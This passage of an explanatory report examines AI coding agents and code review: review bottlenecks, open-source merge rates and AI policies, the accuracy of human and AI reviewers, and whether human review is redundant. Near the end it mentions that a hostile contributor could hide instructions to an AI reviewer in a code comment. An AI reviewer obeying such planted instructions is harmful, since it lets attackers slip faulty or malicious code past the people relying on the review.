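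A company can also let people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The study attributes about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but it couldn't determine how much of the rest was due to AI.

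The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap mostly with automation:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, so by that measure there was no sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that it misses incidents, defects nobody reverts, and code that is hard to maintain. The company officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which didn't reflect the change in who was reading the code.

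Most teams don't seem to approve changes with barely a glance. Woodruff had argued that they did, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version, in which reviewers took longer and commented more. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for Jellyfish's analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its current level. These scenarios show how much a company could gain from faster review, but they don't add to the evidence that a review bottleneck exists, because the model was built around one. Woodruff worries that such numbers will put companies under pressure to weaken review.

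### Is review really to blame?

Reviews could be taking longer for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

More pull requests are almost certainly part of the cause. They make the queue longer, so each change waits longer for a reviewer, as the November version found. But the larger number of pull requests doesn't explain why reviewers also wrote 38.6% more comments on each change, since people in a hurry would normally write fewer.

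The comments suggest that agents' code needs more correction. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, says that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled. It concludes that code quality is a more likely cause than the number of pull requests. But as the queue example shows, the two problems together can be much worse than either alone.

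A study by He and colleagues found less evidence of bad drafts at their company. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may need longer to understand code when its author can't explain it, even if nothing is wrong with it.

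Reviews may also be taking longer because changes are bigger. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software companies, reports from its own data that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the 20% delay remained after they adjusted for size, and Pipeline Mag reports that pull request size stayed flat in Chen and Stratton's August data. Larger changes may slow review at some companies, but they can't be the whole explanation.

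Approval rules can create a queue even when the code is good and most of the team has time to review it. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on their project, and that this person looked at the junior's work about once a week. Another engineer's company had outages caused by AI-generated commits and now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. If such a rule cut the example team's capacity from 25 reviews a week to 20, the time per pass would rise from 0.13 weeks to 0.36, even with the same number of pull requests.

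Nobody knows how common these rules are. If firms introduce them soon after adopting agents, a before-and-after comparison will count the delay they cause as an effect of agents. In a sense it is one, but better code wouldn't shorten the queue until the company relaxed the rule.

Deciding what to build may limit some teams even more than review does. Jellyfish suggests that requirements, design decisions, testing and coordination between teams hold up many of its customers. But review also seems to be a real constraint, because review times rose. If a shortage of good ideas were the only problem, developers would run out of things to build and reviewers would have time to spare. A company that speeds up review may still find that it has nothing worthwhile to build faster, as the unused apps in Demirer and colleagues' data suggest.

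### Shortening the queue

If drafts are the problem, the developer who ran the agent should check its code before asking anyone else to. In the queue example, suppose this cuts the share of pull requests sent back from 25% to 13%, while developers still submit 23% more of them. Reviewers then have only 3.4 fewer reviews to do each week, but the time per pass falls from 2.5 weeks to about 11 hours.

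This check can be worthwhile even if it takes the developer longer than it saves the reviewer. When review limits how much the company ships, using an extra hour of a developer's time reduces output only slightly, while using an extra hour of a reviewer's time reduces it a lot. Agents can do part of the check. In an experiment described earlier, agents that reviewed their own vulnerable code found the flaw about 70% of the time. Self-checks would therefore probably reduce the number of changes sent back, but the experiment didn't measure how much they would shorten a real review queue.

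Developers can ease the bottleneck by submitting fewer pull requests. If the overloaded team in the example dropped its least useful ones and submitted 17 a week instead of 18, the time per pass would fall from 2.5 weeks to about two working days. A target for merged pull requests discourages this, because it rewards developers for submitting useless ones too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) recommends tighter specifications, on the theory that agents will then produce less code with fewer defects.

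Woodruff recommends capping the size of each change. Small changes are easier to understand, and a reviewer who rejects one sends back less work. Developers can also stack them by submitting a series of pull requests that each build on the one before. For the tennis site's waiting list, the first could add the database table, the second the server code and the third the button. The developer can start on the server code while the table is still in review. But if the reviewer rejects the table's design, the other two pull requests may have to change.

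Smaller changes don't help much if the total amount of reading stays the same. If the overloaded team split every pull request in half, and each half took half as long to review, it could do 50 reviews a week and would have 49.2 to do. The time per pass would fall from 2.5 weeks to 1.25 at best. If each half took even 2% longer than that, because the reviewer has to remember what the other half does, the team could do only 49.0 reviews a week and its queue would keep growing. But if the smaller changes also cut the share sent back to 13%, the time per pass would fall to about five hours. Stacking is most useful when it helps reviewers and authors catch mistakes, and a team can check this by comparing how often reviewers send back its small and large changes.

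A company with strict approval rules can limit them to code where a mistake would be expensive. The tennis site might require its most experienced developer to approve changes to payments, but let anyone on the team approve a change to the help page. It can also train a second person to review the payment code. That slows review at first, because the experienced developer has to explain the code, but changes to payments no longer have to wait when that developer is on holiday.

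Some changes may not need a human reviewer. Woodruff and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which ones, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more. Without that, a company can shorten its approval times simply by checking less. Woodruff warns that this looks the same on a dashboard as a real improvement, and that the difference may not show up for months.

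None of these remedies helps a team that is building the wrong thing. Agents are more useful to that team before review. An agent could build a rough version of the waiting list in an afternoon, and the club could show it to ten members. If all ten would rather phone the front desk, the developer can delete the code without anyone having to review it.

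## How do open-source projects deal with pull requests from agents?

Most research on agents' pull requests uses data from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Researchers can see every proposed change on a site like GitHub, the comments on it, and who merged it and when, while companies rarely share such records.

Open-source projects differ from firms in ways that affect the results. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a pull request may come from someone they have never heard of. A manager can tell an employee to test code before asking for a review, but a maintainer can only turn down a stranger's change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Some public projects belong to companies and have paid staff,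 and most studies mix these with volunteer projects.

### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Many of the studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests that covers five agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. Researchers often use only the 33,596 agent pull requests to projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked).

They recognise an agent by the traces it leaves. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, list the ones they checked:

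- Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their own name at the start of the branch name, as in "codex/fix-dates".
- Devin opens pull requests from its own account.
- Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the description.

A developer can make an agent's pull request look like human work by renaming the branch or deleting the line that identifies the agent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked AIDev's human pull requests for bot accounts and mentions of AI tools. They removed 1,044, leaving 5,574 for their comparison. A person is also usually involved in an agent's pull request. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points out that many come from the account of a developer who often works on the project.

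### How often do projects merge them?

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues followed 489 popular Python projects until November 2025. The projects merged 77% of 9,428 agent pull requests and about 85% of pull requests from people. The table shows the merge rate for each agent, and an estimate that adjusts for differences between projects.

| Agent | Merged | Merged, adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 76% | 84% |
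| Codex | 90% | 74% |
| Cursor | 54% | 64% |
| Copilot | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 38% | 43% |

Codex's rate drops by 16 points after the adjustment, probably because many of its pull requests went to projects that merge nearly everything. Claude Code's lead over Codex in the adjusted figures could be due to chance. The tracker *Coding Agents* has more recent rates, from 2026, which range from 91.5% for Claude Code to 43.3% for Google's Jules, with Devin at 61.3%.

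Merge rates didn't clearly rise as projects gained experience with agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts, and the adjusted merge rates were 65%, 64%, 68% and 68%. Chance could explain those differences. When they looked only at the time since each agent's first use, regardless of project, the rate rose for Claude Code and Copilot and fell for Codex.

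The type of task matters more. Agents most often worked on documentation, tests and updates to the outside packages a project uses. Projects usually merged at least 80% of agents' changes to documentation, packages and build settings. They merged roughly 60% to 80% of changes that added new functions or page designs, and sometimes a lower share for code that connects to a language model or evaluates one. A program assigned the task types, and people agreed with its labels on 87 of 100 pull requests.

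People can merge their own pull requests, which raises their merge rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied five repositories that merged 41% of pull requests by agents (nearly all from Devin) and 80% of those by people. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. Agents' pull requests got that approval less often (35% versus 53%), and people often merged without it. In the Airbyte project, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, though someone other than the author had approved only 17. In crewAI, the same deletion was merged under a person's name but stalled when it came from a bot account.

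### Why projects turn them down

Projects may reject an agent's pull request for reasons unrelated to its code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 9,799 agent pull requests that had at least one human comment and came from projects with at least 500 stars. They read 717 closely, with two people judging each one.

| Rejected pull requests (353) | Share |
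|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 35.7% |
| Workflow reason, such as a duplicate or an abandoned change | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

| Merged pull requests (364) | Share |
|---|---|
| Merged without visible changes by a reviewer or in response to one | 79.1% |
| Agent revised the code after feedback | 7.7% |
| Reviewer fixed the code | 7.7% |
| Unclear | 5.5% |

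When people stepped in before a merge, they mostly dealt with missing tests, the settings for automatic checks, or the project's conventions, and seldom with the code's main function.

These results show that merge rate is a poor measure of quality. Projects merged 63% of the 9,799 pull requests and left 37% unmerged, but if the sample is representative, clear failures make up only 13% of the total. Another 12% went unmerged with no visible explanation, so the true failure rate among these decisions could be anywhere from 13% to 25%. Some of the merged changes will also contain faults that nobody noticed.

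Counting only clear failures can also change how agents rank. Devin had the lowest merge rate in this dataset, at 54%, while Codex had 71%. But only 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Clear failures therefore made up about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. The unexplained rejections could reverse the order again, so merge rates aren't a safe guide to which agent writes better code.

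*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects most often closed rejected pull requests from agents after little or no human response. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome for both people and agents.

### Do most of them go unreviewed?

Estimates of the share of agents' pull requests that receive no review vary widely, but they can all be right because they measure different things. Duma and colleagues reported a widely quoted figure of 61%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests from humans. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 80%.

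| Study | Pull requests | What counts as a review | Agents: no review | People: no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, 2025 | A comment by a person or an AI reviewer | 61% | – |
| The same, only projects with both kinds | Merged or not, 2025 | A comment by a person or an AI reviewer | 29% | 35% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, 2025; agents' work from people's accounts | A response from a person other than the author | 79% | 20% |
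| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, February 2026 | Any human comment, including the author's | 12% | 14% |

The 61% depends heavily on which projects are included. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with people, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review. In the remaining projects, 74% of agents' pull requests got no review. The figure also depends on what counts as a review. A change that a maintainer reads and approves without commenting counts as unreviewed, which makes the figure too high. But comments from AI reviewers count as reviews, so the figure understates the share of changes that no person commented on. Excluding AI reviewers, 84% of agents' pull requests had no visible human involvement.

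The 12% is low partly because Agarwal and colleagues count a comment by the pull request's own author as a review. Suppose the developer of a public tennis booking site has Codex fix the reminder emails, writes "Checked this on my phone" under the pull request and merges it. Agarwal and colleagues would count that pull request as reviewed, but Gao and colleagues would not.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that, averaged over projects and the whole period, 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human comment and another 40.1% had comments only from the author. About 75% therefore had no visible input from a second person, compared with 52% of people's pull requests. The 75% figure is close to the 79% in *On Autopilot?*.

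So people did start checking more of what agents write, but the person checking is often the one who ran the agent. Whether that is enough depends on what a team wants from review. The developer is a second reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is approving their own work if the agent counts as a tool. Either way, the developer can catch a coding mistake, but if they forgot about the reminder emails when writing the task, they will probably forget them again when reading the result.

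One-person review of agent pull requests was already normal in 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests, 79% of which were reviewed and fixed by a single developer. Projects merged about 81% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80% of those that several people handled.

Projects also skip review selectively. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that merge some changes unreviewed did so for 69% of agents' tests but 25% of their bug fixes. They suggest that projects decide what to check based on how risky it seems.

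#### How long a merge takes

Agents' changes are merged faster than people's, but the relative gap is narrowing. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight.

Much of the speed seems to come from developers merging their own agents' work. In the data Gao and colleagues used, merged pull requests that involved an agent took about ten hours on average when they came from people's accounts. Those from bot accounts took 2.4 days, similar to ordinary human ones. Only 83 of these 4,751 bot-account pull requests had no response from a person.

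### What rules have projects adopted?

Most of the popular projects that have an AI policy allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found policies in 118 projects. About 51% welcomed these contributions, 27% permitted them and 22% discouraged them. Half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required human oversight. Projects often change these rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, 2026) tracked 92 policy files and found that projects had already revised half of them.

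#### Bans

In November 2026, the catalogue *Open Source Says No* listed 22 projects that ban AI contributions. Servo, a browser engine, rejects anything that a language model generated. The search engine Meilisearch applies its ban to outside contributions, including comments and bug reports. The code library stb refuses even code that AI has only reviewed. Gentoo, a version of Linux, adopted its ban in April 2024.

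#### Disclosure and responsibility

Other projects accept AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it. Hora examined 281 policies and found that 67% required a high level of human involvement and 43% made the contributor accountable. LLVM, a compiler project, adopted a rule in early 2026 that contributors must read AI-written code themselves before they ask anyone else to. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, only a person can sign off a change to certify that they have the right to submit it, and an "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

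#### Limits on who can contribute, and how much

DataFusion, a database project, limits how many pull requests one person can have open, after some contributors submitted more than ten in a day. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to people they have added to the project, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). Flue and tldraw refuse all outside pull requests, and their maintainers run their own agents instead, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026).

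#### Closed bounty programmes

The project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying people to report security holes in 2026, after a flood of low-quality reports. A bounty encourages people to submit many AI-written reports in the hope of one payout, and the maintainers have to investigate them all.

### Can projects enforce these rules?

Bans and disclosure rules depend on contributors being honest, because maintainers can fail to recognize an agent's work, as researchers do. An agent may also break a rule without its user knowing, since agents rarely open a project's policy file unless someone tells them to.

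Contributors may have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 76.3% of the pull requests that disclosed an agent and 87.4% of those the paper classed as silent about using one. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how well the maintainers know the author, so disclosure itself may not have lowered the merge rate.

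A requirement that contributors understand the code they submit is also hard to check, because they can paste a maintainer's questions into a chatbot. A limit on open pull requests is easier to enforce because nobody has to work out whether AI was involved.

### Strict rules or open ones?

The main argument for strict rules is that they protect maintainers' time. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain DataFusion, describes receiving what look like unedited AI replies to review comments within minutes. Lamb can work with an agent directly, so a contributor who only passes messages between them adds work and no value. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, partly because teaching them was an investment in the community, but now plans to focus on people who use the software. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers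 who met at the EuroPython conference kept returning to a similar complaint, the loss of human connection.

Some projects now benefit more from being open to outside contributions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, involve AI. Early AI fixes only hid a bug's symptoms, but over the past year they have mostly become roughly right. Users who once could only report a bug and hope that de Icaza had time to fix it can now send a fix themselves. De Icaza still finds it infuriating when someone pastes a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and posts whatever comes back.

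Strict rules can also shut out people who would have become good contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories that found the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the pressure of AI-generated contributions. Casual contributors write little of the code, so a project that excludes them loses little at first, but it may later have nobody ready to take over when a maintainer leaves.

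Restrictions on outsiders don't make a project safe. Chiang argues that they reduce the number of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks on open-source software, the attackers released malicious code through accounts the projects already trusted.

The most promising rules require what makes a change easier to review, whoever wrote it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 people with code review experience, respondents didn't reject AI-written changes outright, but wanted them to be small, with a stated reason and evidence beyond passing automatic checks. They also wanted contributors to answer questions and look after the code once it is merged. Someone who can't meet these conditions may help more by sending a clear bug report, which a maintainer can give to an agent that already has the project's instructions.

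## What do human and AI reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Code review takes so much time that many teams now give part of it to AI. But human and AI reviewers both miss a lot. In one experiment, people reading a short piece of code for the first time missed a third of the faults researchers had planted in it. In another, AI reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of a set of wrong changes that had already passed their tests. Teams also review code for reasons other than finding faults.

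### What review is for

Teams want four things from a review. It should find faults before users do. It should keep the design coherent, so that the tennis site has one price function instead of three. It should spread knowledge, so that more than one person understands each part of the code. It should also make a named person responsible for the change, someone who has agreed to it and will deal with it if it fails.

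| Aim | Person | AI reviewer | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Yes, but misses many | Yes, but misses many | Only faults that someone has written a check for |
| Keeping the design coherent | Yes, if they know the project | Partly, for example by finding duplicates | Only rules that someone has written down |
| Spreading knowledge | Yes, by reading and asking | Can explain the code, but a person has to read the explanation | No |
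| Placing responsibility | Yes | No | No |

Human reviewers find fewer faults than many teams assume. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites a Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews at the company rarely caught deep logic errors and were useful mainly for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain.

AI reviewers concentrate on the code itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by people and AI agents in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. People did this too, but they also asked the code's author to explain decisions, discussed tests and passed on knowledge about the project. A question such as "Why do we refund the whole booking?" can reveal that the author misunderstood the club's policy, even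 if the code does what the author intended.

### How many faults do people find?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function by hand and another with an AI chatbot. For a third, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each function the participant had produced and five in a ready-made version of the third. A typical fault was a plus sign changed to a minus.

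| Code | Faults found | Average time per fault | Marked lines that were fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

The last row usually applies to someone reviewing a colleague's pull request. It may also come close to describing a developer whose agent worked alone, since the participants in this experiment at least had to prompt the chatbot and fit its code into the project. Ten participants admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done."

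A real reviewer can run the code, which these participants couldn't do while looking for faults. But they knew there were faults to find, and they had only one function to read.

Longer changes are probably harder to check, but the evidence for this is less direct. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which large changes drew less useful feedback. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that agents produce changes too large for reviewers to inspect meaningfully. Neither source gives the share of faults that people find in, say, a 50-line change and a 500-line one, which a team would need to set a sensible limit on size.

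#### Are people too easy on agents' code?

Overall, the field data don't show that reviewers are less careful with agents' code, though its fluency and the agents' confident explanations might make them so. In the comparison of 278,790 conversations, people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on human code. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied also spent longer on reviews after they adopted agents.

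Reviewers may be less attentive when an AI reviewer goes first. In a separate study of 1.02 million pull requests, Zhong and colleagues looked at reviews that an agent had opened or that involved several agents. In 75% to 95% of them, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Many of these changes may have been simple enough to need only a short reply. Settling the question would require an experiment that plants the same faults in code labelled as human-written and code labelled as AI-written.

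Many reviewers are not fully confident that they understand the code they approve. In November 2026, LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

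The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up. Still, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, which does little to support the case for replacing them.

### Does using AI weaken the skills that review needs?

Developers have mostly learned to judge code by writing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI writes some of the code. They had 52 developers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

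The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap in debugging, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing prompts.

The scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Those who delegated the tasks entirely finished in 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who generated code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. However, the 26 people in the AI group fell into six such patterns, so each average is based on only a few people. They also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

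The trial shows that people learn less about something new when AI helps them, at least over an hour or so. It doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite competition teams. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so people who were improving slowly may have turned to AI more often.

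Teams can't easily spot missing skills from the code someone submits, so a good pull request is weak evidence that its author could review someone else's. In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, beginners with an agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood it less well. People who pasted in the task description or accepted the agent's edits automatically understood their code least.

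*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) argues that review can reveal when an author doesn't understand the code, but only if reviewers ask about reasoning and assumptions as well as behaviour. For the payment change on the tennis site, a reviewer could ask, "What happens if the first payment goes through after we've already retried it?" An author who has to ask the agent for the answer probably hasn't checked that case.

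### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer starts when someone opens a pull request. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, describe how CodeRabbit, one of the most widely used, gathers its information. With that as the starting point, a review goes roughly like this:

1. Load the context. The program copies the repository and maps which parts of the code depend on which. It adds the team's settings, related issues and lessons from developers' earlier replies, and it can search the web for documentation.
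2. Run conventional tools. CodeRabbit has more than 25 style checkers and security scanners, and passes their warnings to the model.
3. Raise candidate faults. The model reads the change alongside this context and lists possible problems. Some AI reviewers can also write and run their own tests.
4. Filter the list. Another model or a set of rules can drop candidates that seem wrong, trivial or repeated.
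5. Post comments. Each one appears beside the relevant line, often with a suggested fix.

For the date fix on the tennis site, the map of the code could lead the model to the reminder emails, which print the same stored time. The model might also warn that the new code could crash if a court has no time zone. If the filter wrongly treats every court as having one, it will drop that warning, and the developer will never see it.

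### How accurate are AI reviewers?

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of the faults in a change that the reviewer finds. Suppose a change contains five faults and an AI reviewer posts eight comments, four of which identify real faults. Its precision is 50% (4 of 8) and its recall is 80% (4 of 5). If a filter removes three false alarms and one correct comment, precision rises to 75% but recall falls to 60%. Kwon (2026) warns in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that reporting precision alone hides this drop in recall, because it leaves out what the filter removed.

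#### Wrong changes that pass the tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how well three Claude models judge difficult cases, using 90 changes that agents had written for Django and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests and a manual check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The models could run the code and write tests, but couldn't see the official fix.

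| Model | Wrong changes accepted: low / medium / high effort | Correct changes rejected: low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

These cases are hard because tests had already removed the obvious failures. Accepting some of the changes may also have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model that reviewed the labels judged that the issue didn't require what the failing test checked for. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a harness with an AI review step.

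A reviewer like this still helps. Suppose 1,000 changes pass their tests and 167 of them are wrong, which is about the rate the researchers found for Django. At Opus's medium-effort rates, the reviewer would stop 88 of the wrong changes, let 79 through, and reject 48 correct ones. About 65% of its rejections would be right, and the share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. Each review cost about nine cents.

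#### What developers do with the comments

Developers reject many of the comments that AI reviewers post. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received replies, from 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The table breaks down the rejections.

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
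|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The author had chosen the simpler design on purpose | 23.7% |
| Personal preference | 18.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

About 24% of the comments in the sample were false alarms in the developer's opinion. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep requesting data forever, but the server already prevented that. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the acceptance rate is probably higher now.

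The sample covers only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on code in those projects, because nobody replied to the rest. Developers may have acted on some of the unanswered comments and ignored others, so the true acceptance rate could be well above or below 36%.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether suggested code changes ended up in the project. Developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the human ones. The agents' low adoption rate might partly reflect how many suggestions they make, since a person with time for only a few comments will probably choose the important ones.

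Some vendors have much better figures. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, because engineers may not bother to mark findings they ignore. Osmani also reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%.

#### Faster reviews, but are they better?

The July 2026 study of 1.02 million pull requests compared 207 projects before and after they began using AI reviewers. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in projects that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

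Dividing the time taken by the number of lines makes large changes look quick. If a 1,000-line change and a 100-line change both take two days, the first scores 2 days per 1,000 lines and the second scores 20. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, which may explain some of their apparent speed.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as slow decisions or missing descriptions, and didn't count missed faults. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone, and in 78% to 94% of those with generative AI. Most of the difference came from the "review buddies" sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that reads every pull request triggers this sign automatically, so the result is weak evidence on whether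 AI reviewers miss more faults.

### Is human review redundant?

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people should stop reviewing most changes. The argument has three premises.

**Agents can meet every aim of review at lower cost.** Monperrus cites agents' high scores on SWE-bench and studies in which AI comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers. An agent can also read the whole project, run the tests and write explanations on request.

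The benchmark evidence is weak. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark tests writing fixes, which is a different task from finding faults in them. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus says that nobody has yet properly compared agents and people on a varied set of known faults, and that until someone does, claims in either direction rest on "proxy evidence". Explanations also spread knowledge only if somebody reads them.

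**Human review of agents' code can be useful, but it doesn't keep up with the agents.** Strong evidence shows that the review queue grows as agents get faster. One argument against human review is that it also gives false assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. The evidence that most reviewers approve code without scrutiny isn't strong, since people comment more on agents' code than on human-written code. Reviewers do miss many faults, but one who finds two-thirds of them is still useful.

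**Monperrus argues that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes.** Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, while AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer faults for them to find. The argument could well be true of a spelling correction. For other changes, it depends on how many faults people catch after an AI reviewer has finished and how much damage those faults would have done, and Monperrus gives no figures for either.

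Monperrus also replies to several objections:

- A hostile contributor could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a code comment. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists.
- Keeping a design coherent takes human judgment. Monperrus answers that design documents and separate design meetings do this better than line-by-line review. But they wouldn't have revealed the tennis site's three price functions, which arrived one change at a time.
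- Someone has to be accountable. Monperrus answers that automatic checks already block or allow releases without a named person behind each decision. That leaves open who answers for a bad one. Kerner reports that when an agent writes a change, another reviews it and a system merges it, 48% of the LeadDev respondents would hold the person who requested it accountable and 14% the person who approved it.

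Monperrus's proposal is less radical than the paper's title. It would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, and have an independent agent review the rest. How well this works depends largely on how independent that agent is.

### When the author and the reviewer share blind spots

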